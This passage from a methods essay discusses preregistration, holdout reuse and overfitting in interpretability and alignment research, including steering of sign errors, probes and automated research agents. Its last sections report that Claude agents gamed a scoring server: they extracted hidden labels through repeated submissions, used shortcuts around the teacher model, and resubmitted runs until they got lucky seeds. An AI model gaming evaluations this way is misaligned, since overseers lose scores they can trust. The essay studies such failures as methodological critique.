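| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks on the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of those, failed on the first eligible model | 1 | 5 |

The last two rows come from their own test, which they registered on March 25, 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model.

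The food-diary figure is less impressive than it looks. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so a configuration could easily pass the 53% threshold by chance. Across all the usable results for that task, 24% of configurations counted as hacks. Those that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. Most of the hacks were probably noise, and testing on a fresh set of diaries might have shown this without a new model.

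Hacks on the peer reviews were more persistent. They made up only 12% of the usable results but carried over to the next model 26% of the time. Four of the six that carried over came from giving the model ten reviews at once, which led three successive models from Google and Anthropic to label some human reviews as AI-written. Successive models can share a fault, so waiting for a new model offers little protection against hacks that exploit it.

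The wait is short, with a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day in the period that Thomas and colleagues studied. Their protocol also detected real effects, which they created by resampling the diaries, about as often as a second test on the same model did. Using a newer model without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the team registered could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

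Researchers can still get around the protocol. A researcher could privately register twenty configurations and publish the one that works on the new model. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes registrations public after a set period, but someone would have to look for the other nineteen. The protocol also protects less against hacks when a researcher restricts eligibility to one developer's models, though at least half of the hacks still failed in that case. An employee of the developer may have used the "future" model for months before its release, so registering before the release date is very weak evidence that the employee hadn't already tested the prediction.

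The protocol has a different limitation for causal claims about a model's internals. The steering claim is about M, not the next model, so the researcher would have to register a recipe for finding the counterpart of d in the next model, including which pairs of statements to use and how deep in the model to look. Eligible models would also need published weights. If steering with the new direction lowered false answers by 10 points, the result would support a fairly general claim about the recipe, since the researcher couldn't have tuned it to that model. Testing the layer-10 prediction about M would still require its 1,000 new questions.

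## Registered predictions about sign errors in mathematics, and those that failed

Language models sometimes get every number right in a long calculation but write one plus or minus sign wrong. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* examines where in a model the choice of sign happens and whether steering can change it. The researchers registered predictions and pass rules for five models before testing on new problems. Most of the predictions passed, and the failures are also public, but the registrations still left the researchers a surprising amount of choice.

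### One wrong sign

In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a sum of four terms. The right answer was 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. Qwen got the size of every term right but wrote a minus where a plus belonged, which turned −120 into +120 and gave 323. The other task was integration by parts, ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du, where each use of the rule adds another minus sign to track.

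The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, some correct and some containing a sign error, from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). They fed each model its own solution up to the token before the sign, then compared its scores for "−" and "+". The lead is the log-odds advantage of the sign the model originally wrote, so a lead of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of that sign. A sign flips when an intervention makes a positive lead negative, or the reverse.

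The model doesn't finish the calculation after a flip, so a flip doesn't count as a corrected answer. The researchers tried letting models continue, but under strong steering the solutions often ended without a readable answer.

### What the researchers fixed beforehand

The researchers used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass rules. The held-out batch had 2,253 cases from new problems. For each model, they committed the predictions, the chosen layers and the held-out cases to a Git repository before computing any held-out result. They allowed themselves to restart a test after a crash, but not after a disappointing result.

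The steering direction d̂ comes from the model's output weights: those for "−" minus those for "+", rescaled to length one. At two late layers, the researchers changed the MLP's output h to

h − α(h · d̂)d̂

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. The main setting, α = 3, reverses that part and doubles its size.

As one of two controls, the researchers steered along a random direction of the same size, which flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to d̂, and d̂ comes from the weights that decide between the two signs. Steering along d̂ at other late layers would have been a harder comparison. The researchers did compare layers in a separate experiment, removing the sign component from five layers at once. On Llama's held-out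 determinant errors, this lowered the lead by 4.25 on average, compared with 0.67 for 40 random sets of five layers.

The other control applied the same steering to correct answers. An intervention that repairs mistakes should leave those alone.

### Six predictions and 23 passes

| Prediction | Passed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lead of a wrong sign peaks late in the network | Llama, Qwen, Phi | Gemma, Mistral |
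| 2. The chosen layers push towards the written sign | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi | Gemma |
| 3. The sign direction separates minus from plus (for Phi, ablating the chosen layers has more effect than ablating control layers) | Llama, Mistral, Phi | Gemma, Qwen |
| 4. Removing the direction weakens the written sign (for Phi, it does not) | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi | Gemma |
| 5. Intervening on correct answers has the effect registered for that model (for Phi, steering one layer flips almost no errors) | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi | None |
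| 6. Steering flips errors and the random control does not (for Phi, neither does) | All five | None |

There would have been 30 checks, but the researchers withdrew the pass rule for Gemma's fifth prediction on the day they registered it, before measuring anything. Twenty-three of the remaining 29 checks passed.

### The six misses

| Model and prediction | Registered rule | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
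| Gemma, 1 | In each task, at least 50% of errors peak at layer 55 or later | 42.9% and 39.7% |
| Gemma, 2 | Layers 55 and 58 both push towards the written sign | Layer 55 did (+0.91); layer 58 pushed against it (−0.35) |
| Gemma, 3 | Minus cases score lower than plus cases on the sign direction | The reverse at layers 58 and 60; as predicted only at layer 56 |
| Gemma, 4 | Joint removal lowers the lead by at least 1.5 and beats random layers in at least 30% of cases | 1.24 and 26.2% |
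| Mistral, 1 | At least 60% of integration errors peak at layer 30 or later | 55.7% |
| Qwen, 3 | Minus cases score lower than plus cases at layers 75 and 78 | The reverse at both; as predicted only at layer 79 |

The researchers call the Qwen result a miss and the other five near-misses. "Near-miss" is fair for the percentages, but Gemma's third prediction failed in the same way as Qwen's, with the order reversed, so it seems to be a miss too.

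They blame Gemma's misses on the choice of layers. They had registered layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 later looked strongest in the held-out data. This explanation came after the results and fits them poorly. On the second prediction, layer 55 passed and layer 58 failed. On the third, the predicted order was reversed at layers 58 and 60, the two that were supposed to be better. A cutoff later than layer 55 would only have made the first prediction harder to pass.

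The second miss may be due more to the mix of errors. On determinants, layer 58 pushed towards the written sign by 2.18 on average when Gemma wrote a wrong minus, and against it by 0.98 when Gemma wrote a wrong plus. The discovery batch had 46 errors of each kind, while the held-out batch had 41 wrong minuses and 85 wrong pluses. That change alone would lower the expected average from about +0.6 to about zero. This explanation is also post hoc, but a researcher could test it by registering a separate prediction for each kind of error.

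The question of layers also affects Gemma's one pass, in which steering at layers 58 and 60 flipped 18 of 66 errors. According to the main text, these layers were fixed on the discovery data. According to the appendix, the registered pair was 55 and 58, and 58 and 60 were identified from the held-out data. If the appendix is right, the held-out cases were used both to help choose the layers and to test them.

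### Choices behind the passes

The pass rules differed widely between models. On the fifth prediction, Mistral passed because steering broke 74% of its correct answers, and its rule required at least 40%. Llama passed because a different intervention broke none, and its rule allowed at most 5%. On the sixth, Gemma would pass if at least 5% of errors flipped, and Phi would pass if no more than 10% did. A rate of 7% would therefore have counted as successful steering in Gemma and as a correctly predicted failure in Phi.

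The researchers fixed each rule in advance, so none of this is cheating. But they based the rules on how each model had behaved in the discovery batch, so a pass mostly shows that a model's behaviour repeats on new problems of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence for a general theory of when steering works. To test such a theory, the researchers would need to predict how a sixth model responds before steering it at all.

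The researchers also gave narrow passes no special label. Qwen passed the first prediction with 90 of 147 errors (61.2% against a minimum of 60%) and would have failed with two fewer. Phi fell short on integration by parts (92.2% against 95%) but passed because the researchers had registered that the two tasks would be judged together. The 23 also include Llama's steering test, which the researchers added after registration and labeled exploratory.

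The 29 checks do not include the best-known result, 13 of 14 flips in Llama. Llama's integration problems had their own registration with 12 pass rules, 11 of which passed. The paper reports that score but does not identify the rule that failed, although the registration documents are public.

Outside the registered checks, the researchers could also choose which errors to count. According to the main text, 95% of Mistral's integration errors peaked in the last quarter of the network, while the registered check gave 55.7% with almost the same cutoff. The higher figure covers both batches and leaves out errors whose lead was below 2 at the final layer. This filter makes some sense, since there is little to locate when a model no longer clearly prefers the sign it wrote, but it removed 39 of Mistral's 70 held-out errors. Readers can see the difference only because the registration had specified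 the other way of counting in advance.

### Llama flips and Phi does not

The table shows the results at the strongest setting, α = 3. It combines both batches, except for Llama's determinant errors, which the researchers steered only in the held-out batch.

| Sign the model had written | Llama, determinants | Llama, integration | Phi, determinants | Phi, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus, flipped | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 |
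| Wrong plus, flipped | 29 of 68 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 8 |
| Correct minus, broken | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |
| Correct plus, broken | 0 of 72 | 0 of 46 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 66 |

Llama's 21 of 26 includes 13 of 14 on the held-out cases. That held-out rate is the highest among the ten combinations of model and task, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to nearly 100%. On determinants, Llama's rate was 35%.

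In Llama, the steering made nearly every correct minus sign wrong but did not affect any correct plus sign, so it removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. A researcher who had steered only the incorrect minus signs could have reported that the method fixes sign errors.

Phi hardly responded, although its sign seemed at least as easy to locate. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of the determinant errors counted and in all of the integration errors. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap between tracing facts and editing them, but here the researchers registered their prediction of failure before testing the held-out cases. The prediction held. On determinants, 5 of 122 wrong minuses flipped, and on integration, 3 of 68 did.

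However, a late peak shows only that the sign becomes easiest to read somewhere in the last ten of Phi's 40 layers. It doesn't establish which layers produce the sign. When the researchers removed the sign component from the layers they had identified in Phi, the lead on held-out determinant errors fell by 0.19, compared with 2.70 when they removed it from random sets of five layers. Steering may therefore have failed in Phi because nobody has yet found where the sign comes from, rather than because a well-located decision resists steering.

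### Stamps, amplifiers and redundancy

The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that the models differ because different kinds of layer write the sign. A stamp pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing, while an amplifier strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. Qwen's layer 75 is a stamp. On determinant errors, it pushed towards minus by 1.74 when Qwen wrote a minus, and still by 0.72 when Qwen wrote a plus. Llama's layer 79 is an amplifier, since it pushed towards plus by 2.99 when Llama wrote a wrong plus.

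They conclude that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers, but their flip rates don't fit this conclusion. Steering flipped 35% and 81% of the wrong minus signs in the two tasks for Llama, the clearest amplifier, but only 28% and 37% for Qwen, the clearest stamp.

The size of the lead is a more promising explanation. Phi's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8, or odds of about 54 million to 1. Most other medians were between 5.5 and 7.5, and Mistral's were the lowest, at 3 or below. The strongest planned intervention left about 58% of Phi's lead. In a typical case, that would lower the odds to about 30,000 to 1, still in favor of the wrong sign. The only two discovery cases that flipped had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

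But a large lead can't be the whole explanation. Llama's held-out integration errors had an average lead of 14.6, yet steering moved the wrong minuses by 20.7. The researchers suggest redundancy as a further reason why the push was too weak in Phi. If many layers write the same decision, changing two of them may have little effect. About 15 of Phi's late MLP layers push towards the written sign, and the two steered layers supply only 19% of that push on determinants.

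The researchers had registered the prediction that Phi would not flip, but not the reason. They label their analysis of redundancy exploratory, and it uses only discovery cases. One of its main results is also awkward for the redundancy explanation. When they replaced the output of all 15 layers with averages, the lead on determinant errors fell by only 1.34, and on integration errors the wrong sign grew stronger. They take this to mean that the redundancy extends beyond 15 layers. It could equally mean that these layers are not the main source of the sign, perhaps because attention or earlier layers have already determined it. If both a large and a tiny effect from removing the layers would support the explanation, it is not clear what result would count against it.

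Several tests could:

- Steer all 15 layers at once on new Phi errors, and compare this with steering 15 earlier layers. If the late layers jointly write the sign along d̂, most errors should flip, and the researchers could register a minimum of, say, 50%.
- Compare Phi and Llama errors that have similar leads. If Phi's still flip less often, something other than the size of the lead must matter.
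- Measure the lead and the spread across layers in models that nobody has steered for sign errors, then register a flip rate for each.

The first would be the most informative, because the existing experiments either removed the output of many layers or steered only two. With α = 12, steering Phi at a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering at another layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors, so the direction can change Phi's signs if the steering is strong enough.

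### When the main hypothesis turns out backwards

Function vectors are another way to steer a model. A researcher records the model's activations on a prompt with worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and subtracts its activations on a prompt without them. Adding the difference to the model's activations can make it do the task with no examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected this steering to fail whenever the right answer could not be read from the model's intermediate layers.

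The opposite pattern was more common. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the answer was unreadable, while in only 3 the answer was readable but steering failed. Nadaf reports the reversal at the start of the abstract ("We were wrong") and builds the paper around it.

Nadaf had also registered an accuracy range for each of 12 tasks, including some negative controls, which steering was expected to fail at. Nadaf counts the predictions for two of the three letter-manipulation controls as falsified. Nadaf predicted at most 5% accuracy for capitalising a word, but accuracy reached 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models. The prediction for giving a word's first letter was below 20%, but accuracy reached 36% to 78% in all six models.

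Publishing the predicted ranges makes these failures obvious and lets readers check the verdicts. Nadaf counts the third task, reversing a word, as having behaved as predicted, but the predicted range was 0% to 8% and the results ran from 3% to 39%. The table of predictions also lists the first-letter task as a "boundary test", not a negative control. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths, which makes a prediction of failure harder to meet, so some of the surprise may come from the scoring.

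### Deciding beforehand how to describe a failure

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, left themselves less room to interpret a miss. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and tested whether the models could predict their own rates. After working on a development set, they fixed 13 claims, most with numerical limits, and wrote the text they would use if each one failed. They then scored the test set once. Nine claims held, one held partly and three failed:

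- On the development set, models had predicted themselves better than they predicted other models mainly in two of the evaluations. On the test set, that advantage was −0.11 in one and +0.03 in the other.
- Showing the real test questions to a model that generated practice scenarios had improved predictions by 0.22. On the test set, the change was −0.01.
- The largest models' descriptions of themselves were supposed to be no more accurate than those of smaller models, to within 0.05. The difference was only 0.02, but its confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, too wide to rule out an improvement.

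Many researchers would have counted the third prediction as a success because the difference was not significant. Blandfort and Pawar had required evidence that any improvement was small, so they had to report a weaker conclusion.

Their limits were still loose, because they set upper bounds 0.10 above the development results. They predicted that testing models on generated scenarios would give a correlation below 0.12 with real behaviour. The correlation was 0.105 on the eight evaluations covered by the registration, but 0.14, above the limit, when a ninth evaluation from their main table was included. After seeing the test results, they also added an analysis which found that models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general. This is one of the paper's main findings, and they state that they did not register it.

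### Stopping after the first hypothesis fails

A researcher can also register which tests not to run. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model choosing between two paths in a written maze represents the path it doesn't take. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B each maze and used a probe to try to identify a state on the rejected path from the model's activations just before its answer. To pass, the probe had to beat four simpler methods on a sealed test set.

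The probe beat one comparison method, but across 293 pairs of related mazes it was right about both mazes only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. Sion had registered further tests, such as whether the probe could recover the order of the states, to be run only if the first hypothesis passed. It failed, so Sion did not run them. Sion also did not test whether such representations influence the model's choice, although the stop rule covered only the further probing tests.

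A stop rule keeps a later success from distracting readers from the first failure. It is a drawback when the method caused the failure, as seems to have happened here. Follow-up work on the development data showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt, so the null result is weak evidence about Gemma.

Sion then built a better probe, which got both mazes right about 69% of the time. This result could have been used to rescue the claim, but only two states were possible at that depth of the maze, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could find the other by elimination. A method that did this scored 82%. Sion had already written a protocol for a new confirmatory test, but dropped it.

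In a redesigned maze without this shortcut, the new probe passed its positive controls but identified the rejected path's continuation 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = .18). Sion stopped there, partly because a final test with about 600 new families of mazes would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The paper's tables label its analyses with terms such as exploratory, descriptive, post hoc and not run. These labels matter most for the one encouraging result, which Sion labels exploratory. The probe reached 70.3% accuracy when the rules that differed between two mazes came early in the prompt. In that version, the probe's stored representations of the candidate states could themselves differ between the mazes, so its success doesn't show that the activations before the answer carried the information on their own.

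## Testing on data, tasks and models held out from the search

A registered prediction still needs to be tested on data that played no part in choosing it. A holdout provides such data, but each time researchers look at it, they learn something that may influence their next idea.

### The error bound for one test and for many

Suppose the holdout has n questions drawn independently from T, and each answer scores 1 if it is false and 0 if not. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the measured share of false answers will miss the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives the error bound for one planned test:

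ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 percentage points. It holds because the researcher fixed the test before seeing any of these questions, and so could not have tuned it to them.

If the researcher plans k tests on the same questions, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most k times as large. The bound becomes

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

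| Planned tests on the same 1,000 questions | Error bound, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 |

Adding planned tests therefore widens the bounds only slightly. The bounds are also conservative, because they hold however the answers vary. If 30% of answers are false, the usual 95% margin for one test is about 2.8 points, compared with a bound of 4.3. For a drop in false answers, the bound doubles to 8.6 points, because steering can change a question's score by 1 in either direction.

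### Choosing each test after seeing the last

A researcher who chooses each test based on the last result can exceed these bounds with answers that are no better than chance. Suppose the holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the researcher scores 101 lists of coin-toss answers on it. The best list will get about 54%, which is within the bound. The researcher then reverses every list that scored below 50% and combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined list will get about 60% on the holdout and 50% on new questions.

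That was the 102nd test. The bound for 102 planned tests is only 6.4 points, but it doesn't apply here because the researcher built the combined list from the holdout's own scores, so nobody could have written it down in advance.

A valid bound has to count every test the researcher might have run if the earlier results had been different. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) do this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by measuring how much the researcher has learned from the holdout. If all of that information fits into b bits, the next test has at most 2^b versions, and 2^b replaces k in the bound. Ten yes-or-no replies allow 1,024 versions, so they loosen the bound as much as about 1,000 planned tests would. Exact scores reveal far more, because a score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, and after ten such scores the bound is 19 points. Gelman and Loken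 made the same argument about forking paths but gave no way to quantify it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a researcher use one holdout many times by limiting what each use reveals:

1. The researcher splits the data into a training set, which they can study freely, and a holdout, which only the algorithm can read.
2. After any amount of work on the training set, the researcher submits something to check, such as the share of false answers with d added at layer 10. It has to give each question a value between 0 and 1.
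3. The algorithm compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout.
4. If the two are close, it replies only that they are close. The researcher already knew the training average and has learned one bit.
5. If they are far apart, the result depended on accidents of the training questions. The researcher learns this and gets a figure blurred with random noise, never the exact holdout average.

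The coin-toss trick fails against this algorithm. Each list scores close to 50% on both sets, so the reply is "close" 101 times, and the researcher never learns which lists to reverse.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here the noise keeps any one question from influencing the replies much, so the researcher can't fit later tests to particular questions. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents a later algorithm that gives only yes-or-no replies and accepts a wider range of hypotheses.

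Thresholdout protects only against patterns that appear in the sample by chance. If the right answer to most questions in T is "yes", this will be true in both the training set and the holdout. The algorithm will then confirm a result that depends on most answers being "yes", even though it fails on tasks where they aren't.

### Why AI research agents overfit less than theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have reused ordinary benchmarks for years, with exact scores and no added noise. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites studies in which gains on old benchmarks mostly carried over to new test sets, although by the bounds above this reuse could have made the scores meaningless.

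They tested one possible reason, that a successful strategy can usually be described in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test questions. A researcher could use thousands of scores to build something as contrived as the coin-toss list, but a successful strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size.

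AI agents are useful for testing this because a fresh copy has no memory of the search. On eight datasets, one Claude agent searched for the best model by comparing scores on a validation set (data set aside for comparing attempts). A second agent compressed the strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A third, given only that message and the training data, rebuilt the model. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model did better than the original or at most 5% worse. With an empty message, the rebuilt model was only about as good as the first attempt.

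Bertran and colleagues then told the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best so far, not its score. These agents did at least as well on separate holdout data as agents that saw exact scores. One-bit replies also give a usable error bound. With 50 tries, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, far fewer than the 2^50 sequences that 50 unrestricted yes-or-no replies would allow. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound at the seventh improvement is 4.7 points.

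A positive control confirmed that the rebuilding test can detect overfitting. The researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Agents working from a 128-token message reproduced none of those 38 results and also fell short in 6 of the other 64 cases.

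This is good evidence about agents that see only scores on large validation sets. It is less reassuring for causal experiments on a model's internals, which often use a hundred examples or fewer. With 100 validation examples, the 4.7-point bound would be 33 points. Even a very short description, such as "layer 10, strength 4", leaves a bound of about 21 points if the researcher chose it from 256 such settings using 100 questions.

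### New items, new tasks and new models

| What the researcher holds out | What it tests | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| New items, such as unused questions from T | Whether the effect in M on T is as large as claimed | The original claim fails |
| New tasks | Whether T can give way to a wider class of tasks | The wider claim fails, but the one about T may stand |
| New models | Whether M can give way to a wider class of models | The wider claim fails, but the one about M may stand |

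The held-out batch in the sign-error study had new problems, but the models and the two tasks were the same. A researcher who writes "steering with d reduces false answers" without naming the model M or the task T needs to test the claim on new problems, new tasks and new models.

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, describes a result that disappeared on new prompts. Sadasivan wanted to use a small model's final activations to tell whether its answer was right, so that software could add a warning to doubtful answers. He trained a probe on Gemma 4 E2B's answers to 100 questions about French cooking and checked it by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the answers, testing on the rest, and rotating until every answer had been used for testing. The AUROC was 0.683, where 0.5 is guessing. On 193 new prompts written by another AI model, it was 0.516.

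Cross-validation had tested the probe on answers it had not seen, but they came from the same batch as the training answers. Sadasivan describes the fresh prompts as coming from the same distribution, but this may not be quite right, since Gemma answered 58% of the first batch correctly and only 28.5% of the second. The probe may never have worked, or it may have picked up a real signal that doesn't carry over to harder questions. Testing it on a new batch from the original source would help distinguish these explanations. The difference hardly matters for the planned use, because a warning system has to work on whatever people ask.

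Sadasivan then tried the usual ways to rescue a failed result. Probes for four other qualities of the answers, such as suitable hedging, all failed. Averaging the last four layers raised the AUROC only to 0.557, and a second model, SmolLM2, gave 0.519. The SmolLM2 result is weak evidence because that model got only 9 of the 193 answers right.

Sometimes a result needs to be checked with a second version of the measure. An earlier draft by Sadasivan reported that a training method raised a small model's score on a coding test by 15.3 points. The test cut off replies at 512 tokens. With the limit raised to 1,024, the trained model scored 28%, below the untrained model's 36%.

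When a claim is about a whole class of networks, each network is one item in the sample. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud registered a prediction about a mechanism in Elman networks, an early kind of recurrent network, and tested it blind on 300 new networks, with an AUROC of 0.97. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds, so the procedure could clearly reject bad ideas. Few researchers could train 300 large language models for such a test, which is one reason that claims about "language models" usually rest on a handful of models.

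### A baseline that searches as widely

Researchers often have no data left to hold out, but they can still correct the baseline. When researchers have tried many prompts and kept the best, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing it with the best of equally many random guessers.

The calculation is short. Let F(j) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most j of n questions right. The probability that t independent guessers all get at most j right is F(j)^t, so the best of them gets exactly j with probability F(j)^t − F(j−1)^t. The expected accuracy of the best guesser is therefore

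(1/n) · Σ j · [F(j)^t − F(j−1)^t], summed over j from 0 to n.

If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions under each of ten prompts, the expected accuracy of the best prompt is 57.5%, not 50%. A single prompt would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time, but the best of ten would do so 25% of the time, and the best of 200 almost always.

Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompts of six models, on 16 tasks. The best set beat a single random guesser in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were sets. This second standard may be slightly too strict, because the guessers are independent while different prompts tend to produce overlapping answers. When the chosen set is tested once on held-out questions, a single guesser is the right comparison.

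Causal claims need the same treatment. If the steering researcher tried d at 20 layers and five strengths, each random direction should also be judged by its best result across 100 settings. A random direction tried once, at the layer and strength that suited d, is too easy to beat. Jing and colleagues gave their random directions several chances, and Wang and Veitch went further by searching for the best edit at random heads.

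### Claude agents and a score of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a search that was far wider than most human researchers could manage. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

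PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these were 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR would be 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose them because they left a large performance gap to recover, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

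The researchers used new tasks to test the causal claim that the agents' training method closes most of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human result on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers allowed new settings on these tasks but no change to the method, so both scores may include a little luck from tuning.

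Moving to a larger model was less successful. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system and data, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's two accounts differ about which method the researchers tried. The summary says it was the most effective one, while the full report describes one with a PGR of 0.78. If the full report is right, nobody has tested the method with a PGR of 0.97 on a production model.

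Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get good enough signals out of Sonnet. The method needs the untrained model's opinion of which reply is better, and they obtained it only by asking for a single letter, A or B. They suggest letting the model reason first. This explanation came after the failure, but it can be tested because it predicts that better questioning will produce a gain. Wen and colleagues also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents found them.

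The agents exploited the test. They never saw the right labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. An agent could work out the right label for an example by changing that one prediction and checking whether the score rose, and some agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some of these tricks also succeeded on harder problems of the same kind, so testing on those problems could not expose them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets.

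### Withheld benchmarks and larger models

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), included holdouts in its design. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

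The agents submitted trained models and never saw a test question. Before each run, they had to describe the method in a short paper that they could not change afterwards. The researchers then used three further tests:

- **A withheld benchmark.** The agents knew that one existed but not what it was, and its data sat under a user account that they could not read. For hallucination it was a new dataset, while for power-seeking it was only new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked against. The top method beat the untrained model in all ten cases.
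- **Larger models.** The researchers applied one method per behaviour to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.
- **An automated audit.** In Petri, one AI model invents situations meant to provoke the behaviour and a judge model rates the conversation. The agents' methods did better than no training for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

Chen and colleagues compared the leading methods on the withheld benchmark to choose one for the second and third tests. They therefore treat that benchmark as a validation set and only the audit, which they had not used to select anything, as a holdout.

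The agents needed to work against several benchmarks to find methods that generalized. When one team worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. The agents had not seen the questions in any of the three, so testing only on new questions from the first benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Three larger teams, each working against one jailbreak benchmark, did no better on the benchmarks they had not used.

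Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better result in the audit. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit, where lower is safer, while a method from the middle of the benchmark ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the gain in benchmark score from the middle of the ranking to the top may have come from luck or a closer fit to the benchmarks, or the audit may be too coarse to detect it. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of the two behaviours and leave the question open.

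They also claim that the methods largely preserve the models' other abilities, but their test was too weak to detect a drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed, even though scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points for five.

### Resubmitting until the score is lucky

An agent can raise its score without improving its method by running the method several times and keeping the best score. Training involves random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed, so runs of the same method with different seeds get different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above the method's average score, and the best of 100 about 5 points above it.

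Agents did this in both studies. In April, one agent tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions solved the problem only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks.

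The 0.97 on the chat test is probably partly due to luck. But that luck can't explain the 0.94 on mathematics, because the lucky seeds and leaked labels belonged to the chat data.

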